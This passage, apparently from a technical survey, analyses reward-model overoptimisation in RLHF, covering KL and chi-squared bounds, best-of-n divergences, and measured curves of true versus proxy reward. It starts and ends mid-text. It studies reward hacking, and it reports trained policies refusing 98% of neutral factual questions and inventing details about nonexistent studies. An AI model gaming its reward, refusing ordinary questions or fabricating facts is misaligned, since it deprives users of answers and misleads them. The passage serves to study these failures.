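To apply any of these bounds to a real reward model, an engineer must know something about the distribution of its errors, and a rare error is easy to miss. Suppose people judge the true reward of 1,000 responses drawn from the reference policy in the example. There is a 90% chance that the faulty response is not among them, in which case the estimated variance of the error is zero and every chi-squared budget appears safe.

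## How much reward a KL budget allows

The inequalities so far limit how much any policy can change an average. For KL divergence, we can also work out which policy gets the most proxy reward within a budget and how close it comes to that limit.

### The optimal policy

The proof of the Donsker–Varadhan formula already contains the solution to the KL-penalised problem. Setting $h = \hat r/\beta$ in that proof and multiplying by $\beta$ gives, for any policy $\pi$,

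$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \beta\log Z_\beta - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\beta),$$

where

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\exp(\hat r(y)/\beta)}{Z_\beta}, \qquad Z_\beta = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\exp(\hat r/\beta)].$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$, so the exponential tilt $\pi_\beta$ is the unique best policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof for a finite set of responses, along with the corollary that any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\beta)$. An exponential tilt is also optimal under a KL budget. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves this by convexity, with the strength of the tilt set so that the KL divergence equals the budget.

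Under the optimal policy, the logarithm of the density ratio is linear in the proxy reward, $\log w = \hat r/\beta - \log Z_\beta$. The toy policy with the garbled summary doesn't quite fit this, because its log-ratio rises by 0.92 between rewards of 1 and 2 but by only 0.69 per unit between 2 and 4. It is still nearly optimal, since its average proxy reward is 2.6 and the exponential tilt with the same KL divergence (0.37 nats, at $\beta \approx 1.34$) averages 2.603.

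Averaging $\log w$ under each policy and subtracting gives the exact gain:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r] = \beta\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi_\beta)\big).$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity and claims that it disproves an earlier belief that reward grows with the square root of KL divergence. But the identity also contains $\beta$, which changes with the budget, so it doesn't by itself show how reward grows with KL divergence. For a normally distributed reward, the identity gives exactly square-root growth.

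### The square-root law

Suppose the proxy reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Exponential tilting then raises its mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$, and the KL divergence is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, half the square of that rise in standard deviations. So

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi_0)}.$$

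This equals the sub-Gaussian bound, so no policy with the same KL divergence can achieve a larger gain. A gain of one standard deviation requires 0.5 nats, two require 2 nats and three require 4.5 nats. Halving $\beta$ doubles the gain and quadruples the KL divergence. The quadrupling is fairly close to the fivefold increase in the summarisation runs by Stiennon and colleagues.

Mroueh offers the sub-Gaussian bound as an explanation for experiments in which proxy reward rose roughly with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. An upper bound can't fully explain such a curve, because a poor optimiser could end up anywhere below the bound. But if the reward is nearly normal, a nearly optimal policy would follow the square-root curve itself. For small budgets, any reward with finite exponential moments has an optimal gain of approximately its standard deviation times $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, even if it isn't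 normal.

Mroueh also points out that a better algorithm can't exceed the sub-Gaussian limit, but a reference policy whose rewards have a heavier upper tail would raise it. For example, suppose the proxy reward has an exponential distribution with mean and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Tilting gives another exponential distribution with a larger mean $m$, and the KL divergence is $m - 1 - \log m$. A gain of 10 therefore requires 7.6 nats, at which a normal reward with the same standard deviation would gain only 3.9. The sub-gamma bound, with both constants equal to 1, allows a gain of 11.5 at this divergence. At high divergence, the gain in this example grows almost in proportion to the KL divergence instead of its square root. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ has an infinite mean under the reference policy and the penalised objective has no maximum.

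The bound can be tighter if we also know how the reward is distributed under the trained policy. Let the reward be sub-Gaussian with constant $\sigma_0$ under the reference policy and $\sigma_\pi$ under the trained one. For every order $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, Mroueh proves that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r] \le \sqrt{2\big((1-\alpha)\sigma_\pi^2+\alpha\sigma_0^2\big)\frac{D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_0)}{\alpha}},$$

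where $D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary KL bound. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, it becomes $\sigma_\pi\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)}$, with the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction.

The Rényi bound helps when training makes rewards less spread out. Suppose the reward is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before training, and mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 afterwards. The actual gain is 1, while the ordinary KL bound is 1.28 and the reversed KL bound is 1.19. When exponential tilting shifts a normal reward without changing its spread, the Rényi bound equals the actual gain at every order.

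### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling isn't an exponential tilt, but we can calculate its divergences exactly if the proxy reward has a continuous distribution. Give each response a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that a reference response has a lower proxy reward. Under the reference policy, $u$ is uniformly distributed. The highest of $n$ independent ranks is below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the kept response's rank has density $nu^{n-1}$. The reference density is 1, so this is also the density ratio, $w = nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is then

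$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log(nu^{n-1})\,du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the last integral equals $-1/n$. The chi-squared divergence is the average of $w^2$ under the reference policy, minus one:

$$\int_0^1 n^2u^{2n-2}\,du - 1 = \frac{n^2}{2n-1}-1 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}.$$

Mroueh does the same calculation with the order statistics, or sorted values, of exponential random variables. Neither formula depends on the reward model. For large $n$, the KL divergence grows like $\log n$ and the chi-squared divergence like $n/2$. The table compares the resulting bounds, in standard deviations, with the actual gain for a normally distributed reward.

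| n | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Actual gain | KL bound | Chi-squared bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.3 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 22.3 |

With 16 draws, best-of-$n$ achieves a gain of 1.77, which is 8% below the KL bound. An exponential tilt would achieve the same gain with 1.56 nats instead of 1.84. Best-of-$n$ is closer to optimal when the reward is uniformly distributed between two values, where best-of-16 uses 0.002 nats more than the optimal policy with the same average reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a variant called Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of draws random. For a uniformly distributed reward, its KL divergence exceeds the optimum by at most 0.007 nats.

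Real language models give individual responses positive probability, so the formulas are only upper bounds. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this for KL divergence in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, correcting several earlier papers that had treated the formula as exact. A response with positive probability occupies an interval of ranks from $a$ to $b$, and best-of-$n$ selects it with probability $b^n - a^n$. By the data-processing inequality, merging the ranks in an interval into one response can lower a divergence but cannot raise it. Mroueh uses this inequality to extend the result to infinite sets of responses and to other f-divergences, including chi-squared. Equality holds if different responses have different rewards and the reward has a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

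The difference between the formula and the actual KL divergence can be large. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As $n$ grows, best-of-$n$ picks the better answer almost every time, and the KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats for $n = 16$ and keeps growing with $n$.

If no response has probability above $\delta$, however, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 10^{-8}$ that is 0.02 nats, so the formula is accurate for most long answers but less reliable for short ones. Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts including "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers have most of the probability, and found the formula loose even at about 20 draws. Their own estimator,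 which uses the reference probability of the selected response, stayed much closer to the exact value. Curves that plot reward against the formula's KL divergence therefore make best-of-$n$ look slightly worse than it is.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-$n$ with the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, which they estimated by sampling 10,000 responses per prompt from the reference policy and reweighting them. They tested a 1-billion-parameter model on summarising Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model on answering harmful prompts safely. Best-of-$n$ stayed on or near the estimated limit throughout. PPO and GRPO, a related reinforcement learning algorithm, fell well below it even after an extensive search over training settings. The estimated limit is least certain at high KL divergence, since 10,000 samples will usually miss responses rarer than one in 10,000.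 The comparison also uses the same rewards that the algorithms were optimising, so it doesn't show which algorithm gains more true reward.

### A floor on true reward

The KL inequality also applies to the true reward. If $r$ is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy with constant $\sigma$, then every policy within a KL budget $K$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] - \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

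This floor holds for any reward model, even one that ranks every response backwards. If the true reward is normally distributed and the proxy reward is its negative, optimising the proxy lowers the true reward exactly to the floor.

If true reward is normally distributed, a budget of 1 nat puts the floor 1.4 standard deviations below the reference average, and about 8% of reference responses are worse than that. At 3.8 nats, the smallest divergence among the summarisation policies described earlier, the floor is 2.8 standard deviations below the average, and about 0.3% of reference responses are worse. At 10 nats, only about one reference response in 260,000 is worse. A KL budget typical of RLHF therefore rules out only a very severe fall in true reward.

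The constant $\sigma$ also has to account for rare disasters, so it can be many times larger than the standard deviation, as with the rare reward error.

### From proxy gain to true gain

To say more about the true reward, we need an assumption about how it relates to the proxy. Mroueh gives two results that use such an assumption, Propositions 4 and 5.

Proposition 4 concerns the optimal policy $\pi_\beta$. Let $\pi^*_\beta$ be the policy we would get by tilting the reference policy with the true reward instead of the proxy, at the same $\beta$. Since $\hat r = r + \varepsilon$, tilting $\pi^*_\beta$ by $\varepsilon/\beta$ gives $\pi_\beta$. The Donsker–Varadhan formula, with $\pi^*_\beta$ as the starting policy, then implies

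$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\varepsilon]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\varepsilon] \ge \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\varepsilon-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\varepsilon]}{\beta}\Big)\Big].$$

Up to this point, the argument assumes nothing about whether the proxy overestimates the true reward. Mroueh then assumes that the right-hand side is at least $\delta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_0)$ for some $\delta > 0$. In words, the proxy overestimates the true reward, and does so more as the policy moves away from the reference. If the proxy is also sub-Gaussian with constant $\sigma$, then

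$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi_0)} - \delta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_0).$$

Mroueh's explanation of why true reward eventually falls assumes its conclusion. If the average error grows at least linearly with KL divergence, while the proxy reward grows at most with its square root, the error must eventually outgrow the proxy reward (provided that the two KL divergences, which belong to different policies, grow together).

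The assumption can also fail when the true reward is normal with variance $\sigma_r^2$ and the error is independent normal noise with variance $s^2$. The inequality then holds only for $\delta \le \beta s^2/\sigma_r^2$, so no fixed $\delta$ works as $\beta$ approaches zero. Proposition 4 also gives only an upper bound on true reward, so it doesn't limit how far true reward can fall.

Proposition 5 concerns best-of-$n$. It assumes that the proxy differs from the true reward by at most $a$ on every response, in either direction, so it doesn't require overestimation. With a sub-Gaussian proxy, the gain in true reward is at most

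$$\sigma\sqrt{2\Big(\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}\Big)} + 2a\,t_n,$$

where $t_n$ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between best-of-$n$ and the reference policy, about 0.78 for $n = 16$ and 0.99 for $n = 1{,}000$. The same reasoning gives a lower limit, the proxy gain minus $2a\,t_n$. If the proxy reward keeps rising with $n$, as it does for a normal distribution, the true reward must therefore rise too in the long run. This conclusion again comes from the assumption, since an error that always lies between $-a$ and $a$ can't shift by more than $2a$ on average. To use the result, an engineer would need to know the reward model's largest error on any text the policy could produce, including text that no labeller has ever seen.

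### Why normal rewards never produce a decline

Suppose that, under the reference policy, the proxy and true rewards are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$ and standard deviations $\hat\sigma$ and $\sigma$. The average true reward of responses with a given proxy reward is then a straight-line function with slope $\rho\sigma/\hat\sigma$. Exponential tilting treats all responses with the same proxy reward alike, so it doesn't change this relation. The gain in true reward is therefore $\rho\sigma/\hat\sigma$ times the proxy gain of $\hat\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$:

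$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] = \rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi_0)}.$$

If $\rho$ is positive, true reward never declines, however small the KL penalty. With $\rho = 0.5$ and both standard deviations equal to 1, 8 nats of KL divergence raise the proxy by 4 and the true reward by 2. The average error also shifts by 2, but this shift never exceeds the proxy gain. If $\rho$ is negative, true reward falls from the start. True reward does not rise and then fall in either case. The slope argument also applies to best-of-$n$, but not to a training run that changes the text in ways unrelated to the proxy reward.

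*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses a model of this kind, with independent normal noise, to relate a reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses to the reward lost by optimising it. For jointly normal rewards, the proxy ranks a random pair correctly with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. An accuracy of 67% corresponds to $\rho = 0.5$, and 75% to $\rho = 0.71$. In this model, optimising even a reward model with 55% accuracy would keep improving the policy, but more slowly.

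The correlation between proxy and true reward can disappear among the highest-scoring responses without any decline in true reward. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that, for jointly normal rewards, the correlation tends to zero further into the tail of the proxy. The true reward still keeps rising if its variance exceeds that of the error, a condition that guarantees a positive $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.71$ overall, the correlation within the top 1% of proxy scores is only about 0.30, because those scores differ so little. The average true reward of that group is still 1.9 standard deviations above the overall mean.

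The true reward can therefore rise and then fall only if its relation to the proxy reward changes as the policy moves away from the reference policy. This fits the explanation Gao and colleagues give for the fall they observed.

The toy example shows such a change when the garbled summary is rare. The reference probabilities are now 0.599 for the plain summary, 0.4 for the careful one and 0.001 for the garbled one. With the same rewards as before, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.97. The table shows the results of exponential tilting, and its last column gives the jointly normal prediction based on that correlation.

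| β | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Jointly normal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tilting | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.67 | 1.63 | 1.65 |
| 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.83 | 1.69 | 1.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 2.05 | 1.64 | 1.97 |
| 0.33 | 2.98 | 2.93 | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| 0.25 | 5.80 | 3.75 | 0.24 | 3.02 |

At first, tilting mostly replaces plain summaries with careful ones, and both rewards rise. The true reward peaks at about 0.4 nats. After that, the garbled summary's share of the output grows, reaching 88% by 5.8 nats.

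## Measured curves of true reward against KL divergence

Gao and colleagues repeatedly observed true reward rise and then fall, which never happens when the rewards are jointly normal. Their main policy had 1.2 billion parameters. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained the proxies on 90,000 pairs and tested them on the rest. The labels contained no noise, because the response with the higher gold reward was always labelled as preferred. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using best-of-$n$ sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the average gold reward. They shifted the scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1.

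The reward curves are smooth when averaged over prompts, but not for a single prompt. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, the selected answer was about potholes and had a gold reward of 0.55. This is higher than the reward for the correct answer, a sponge, so the gold model is also an imperfect measure of how well a riddle is answered.

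### Where the curves peak

Let $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}$. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and each proxy. This $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient of earlier sections.

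The best-of-$n$ curve has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. The reinforcement learning curve has slope $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so it peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta^2)$ | $\exp(2\alpha/\beta - 2)$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta\exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$ |
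| KL divergence where the gain is back to zero | $\alpha^2/\beta^2$ | $\exp(2\alpha/\beta)$ |

($\alpha/2\beta$ is the value of $d$ at the peak, although a caption in the paper gives it as the maximum best-of-$n$ score.) A best-of-$n$ policy loses all its gain when its KL divergence reaches four times the value at the peak. For reinforcement learning the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the fall is more gradual.

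As the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, $\beta$ fell smoothly for both methods, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For best-of-$n$, $\alpha$ also changed smoothly, but for reinforcement learning a single value of $\alpha$ worked for every proxy size. A small reduction in $\beta$ moves the reinforcement learning peak a long way because the peak's location depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves that peak from 7.4 to 20.1 nats, but the best-of-$n$ peak only from 1.0 to 1.6 nats.

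The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to $d$, with a slope greater than $\alpha$. Gao and colleagues attribute this difference in slope to ordinary noise, and $\beta$ mostly to failures on unfamiliar text. On this interpretation, larger proxies have a lower $\beta$ because they are more robust.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it still predicted the gold reward well when they then ran an experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very small divergences. They kept it because an alternative with a finite slope, using $\log(1+d)$, extrapolated much worse.

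PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO peaked at a higher gold reward. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard two methods have optimised, since changes unrelated to the reward also increase KL divergence.

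They also varied the amount of data and the size of the policy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold rewards, but four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher gold reward, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

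### A KL penalty that acts like early stopping

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty while keeping the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. With a heavier penalty, the gold reward levelled off earlier in training. But the penalty did not change the gold reward at any given KL divergence.

Early stopping means ending a training run before it converges. Suppose an unpenalised run passes through a KL divergence of 10 nats on its way to 100, while a penalised run settles at 10. If the penalty acts only like early stopping, the two policies have the same gold reward at 10 nats, and an engineer could simply save the unpenalised policy at that point. The penalty then determines where on the curve training ends, but doesn't raise the curve. In either case, the engineer needs some measurement of true reward to know where to stop.

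As the theory predicts, the penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence. The gold reward didn't increase, so all of the extra proxy reward was error.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, most of which they left at their defaults. PPO also has a built-in penalty on moving too far from a recent version of the policy, which indirectly slows movement away from the reference policy, so even their runs without an explicit KL penalty were partly constrained. They don't know why this indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

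### Direct alignment without a reward model

Direct alignment methods train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Under the optimal KL-penalised policy, the reward equals $c\log w(y)$ up to a constant, where $c$ is the penalty coefficient (renamed here to keep it apart from the fitted $\beta$). Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(c\log w(y_c) - c\log w(y_r)\big),$$

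which an engineer can minimise over the policy directly. This is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, replace $-\log\sigma(z)$ with $(z-1)^2$ and $\max(0, 1-z)$.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used each of these methods, at seven values of the penalty coefficient, to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset, instead of using a gold reward. This win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. It began to fall almost immediately for the 1-billion-parameter model, but showed little or no decline for the largest model trained with IPO. Models with weak penalties often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

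Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which is the best-of-$n$ formula with a free intercept, fitted about as well. The data therefore support the rise and fall but don't distinguish between the two formulas. Neither formula could hold at very high divergences, because a win rate can't go below zero.

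A method without a reward model can still overoptimise one, because the trained policy defines an implicit reward, $c\log w$, and the comparisons constrain it only on the responses they include. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, A, B and C. One comparison prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and none includes C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy does too, whether they get 50% each or 1% each with the other 98% going to C.

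### Later reinforcement learning runs

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, reproduced the fall in gold reward with openly available models. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO against proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, the gold reward dropped below its starting level.

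They then repeated the whole process for four rounds, each time collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's responses and retraining the proxy. Gao and colleagues had made a prediction for this case. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, and both the constants and the way distances add up stay the same, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

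Under this formula, the peak is $k$ times as high as with one round and occurs at $k^2$ times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short.

Wolf and colleagues found much smaller benefits. Retraining reduced overoptimisation, especially when the proxy was trained on the comparisons from all rounds, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting each round from the reference policy worked best, whereas the prediction assumes that each round continues from the last. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy didn't recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The rounds were long enough for the policy to overoptimise within each one, so this isn't a clean test of the prediction.

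Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) saw hardly any fall in gold reward in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies of similar size, with a KL penalty, and averaged two larger reward models to get the gold reward. By the end of training, the policies had moved 112 to 261 nats from their reference policies. The proxy reward was still rising, but the gold reward had levelled off. Between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain had no matching gain in gold reward. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold reward did not fall up to $n = 256$, or about 4.5 nats. This may be because their proxies were near the top of the size range that Gao and colleagues tested, where $\beta$ is smallest.

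Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. This fits their explanation, but a stronger penalty could also act like early stopping, keeping the policy from moving as far along the same curve. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the runs at equal KL divergence.

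Behaviour can also change greatly while the average stays flat. Before reinforcement learning, the Llama policy left 21% of neutral factual questions unanswered. After training against a Llama proxy, it left 98% unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up instead. Policies trained against a Qwen proxy almost always invented details when Wang and colleagues asked about studies, laws and companies that didn't exist.

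### How much optimisation the data can support

More comparisons make a better proxy, so the best KL budget should depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derive this relationship from a simple selection problem.

They imagine a large collection of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability $p$, independently of the others. Annotators compare $M$ pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt that will follow. A reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards earns $\mu$ on average. A trained policy sees the comparisons and chooses an admissible response, subject to an average KL divergence of at most $K$. Its gain over $\mu$ can't exceed

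$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ is the square-root bound of the previous section. For the limit from $M$, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which at most $2pM$ are admissible on average. The comparisons say nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than always finding the best admissible response among those compared. Let $Z$ be that response's gold reward minus $\mu$, or zero if none is above $\mu$. For any positive $t$,

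$$\mathbb{E}[\exp(tZ)] \le 1 + 2pM\exp(t^2\sigma^2/2) \le (1+2pM)\exp(t^2\sigma^2/2).$$

Jensen's inequality turns this into $\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \log(1+2pM)/t + t\sigma^2/2$, and minimising the right-hand side over $t$ gives the bound. This is the same minimisation as in the proof of the KL bound, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of the KL divergence.

The bound grows very slowly with data. If $p = 0.01$, the gain is at most $3.9\sigma$ with 100,000 comparisons and $4.5\sigma$ with a million.

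To show that a policy can come close to the bound, Aouad and colleagues pick about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which gives their full ranking. The policy then picks the best of a random subset small enough to stay within the KL budget. For large $K$ and $p\sqrt{2M}$, the gain is close to $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. Taking the square root of $M$ only halves its logarithm, so this gain and the upper bound eventually differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$. The difference can be larger at realistic sizes. With $p = 0.01$, 100,000 comparisons and no limit from $K$, the gain is about $1.7\sigma$, less than half of the upper bound. A similar result holds for noisy labels, because each response takes part in many comparisons and the noise averages out.

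Their advice is to set the budget $K$ near $\log(pM)$, or roughly $\log M$ ignoring $p$. A smaller budget gives up some of the possible gain, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Their theorems support the first claim but not the second. The proxy in their proof is the average gold reward of each response given the comparisons, so a policy's expected gold reward always equals its expected proxy reward. A larger budget can't lower the best achievable proxy reward, so in this model it can't lower the gold reward either, which levels off when the data run out.

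### Testing the dependence on data

Aouad and colleagues tested the $\log M$ part of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Larger datasets therefore also had more varied prompts, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

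For each proxy, they ran best-of-$n$ with $n$ up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also approximated exponential tilting by reweighting the same 8,192 responses per prompt. They fitted the peak rewards with a constant plus a multiple of some function of $M$. The table gives the $R^2$, the share of the variation that each function explains, for four of their ten settings.

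| Proxy and labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4B, noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth like $\sqrt M$, but it barely distinguishes $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the difference between these two fits was not statistically significant in any setting, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better, and the difference was significant when the labels had no noise.

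The two are hard to tell apart over this range of $M$. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ only rises from 6.4 to 12.6, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ is almost a straight line in $\log M$. The best-fitting line is off by only about 2% of the curve's total rise. The fits do show that each tenfold increase in data adds a roughly constant amount to the peak reward.

The fits also describe the height of the peak, whereas the advice about $K$ concerns its location. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of 8.0 nats, which is less than $\log M$ for any $M$ above about 3,000. So unless $p$ is small, a budget of $\log M$ was outside the tested range for most of the dataset sizes.

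Aouad and colleagues left training a policy by reinforcement learning to future work, and the advice probably doesn't carry over to it directly. In the first round of the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the proxy learned from about 1,000 comparisons ($\log M \approx 6.9$), but the gold reward went negative only at around 200 nats. PPO needs more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ or exponential tilting for the same gain, so an engineer who stopped a PPO run at $\log M$ nats might stop far too early.

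### Which features the theory explains

For a nearly normal proxy reward, the square-root law explains the early part of these curves. It also applies to the gold reward as long as the relation between the two rewards stays the same. Gao and colleagues found that the best-of-$n$ proxy reward curve flattened slightly as $d$ increased. A normal reward would curve very slightly upward, so their proxies may have had lighter upper tails than a normal distribution.

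If the gold and proxy rewards are jointly normal and both have standard deviation 1, the ratio of the gold gain to the proxy gain equals the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards. The proxies that Wang and colleagues used had correlations of about 0.71 with the gold reward, so about 29% of the proxy gain should be error. For best-of-$n$ at 4 nats, they measured an error share of 24% to 37%. The agreement is good, though the check is rough because their scaling pools responses to different prompts. After reinforcement learning to more than 100 nats, the error share was 41% to 66%, which the normal model doesn't predict.

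Wang and colleagues also found that this share falls when proxies are trained on more data. For best-of-64, it was 42% with 5,000 training pairs, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. In the normal model, this would mean the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.83.

To get a fall in gold reward, we need a further assumption about the reward error. One simple assumption produces Gao's best-of-$n$ formula exactly. Let the proxy reward $s$ be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that responses with proxy reward $s$ have an average gold reward of $as - bs^2$, up to a constant. Exponential tilting raises the average of $s$ by $\sqrt2\,d$ and the average of $s^2$ by $2d^2$. The gold gain is then

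$$\sqrt2\,a\,d - 2b\,d^2,$$

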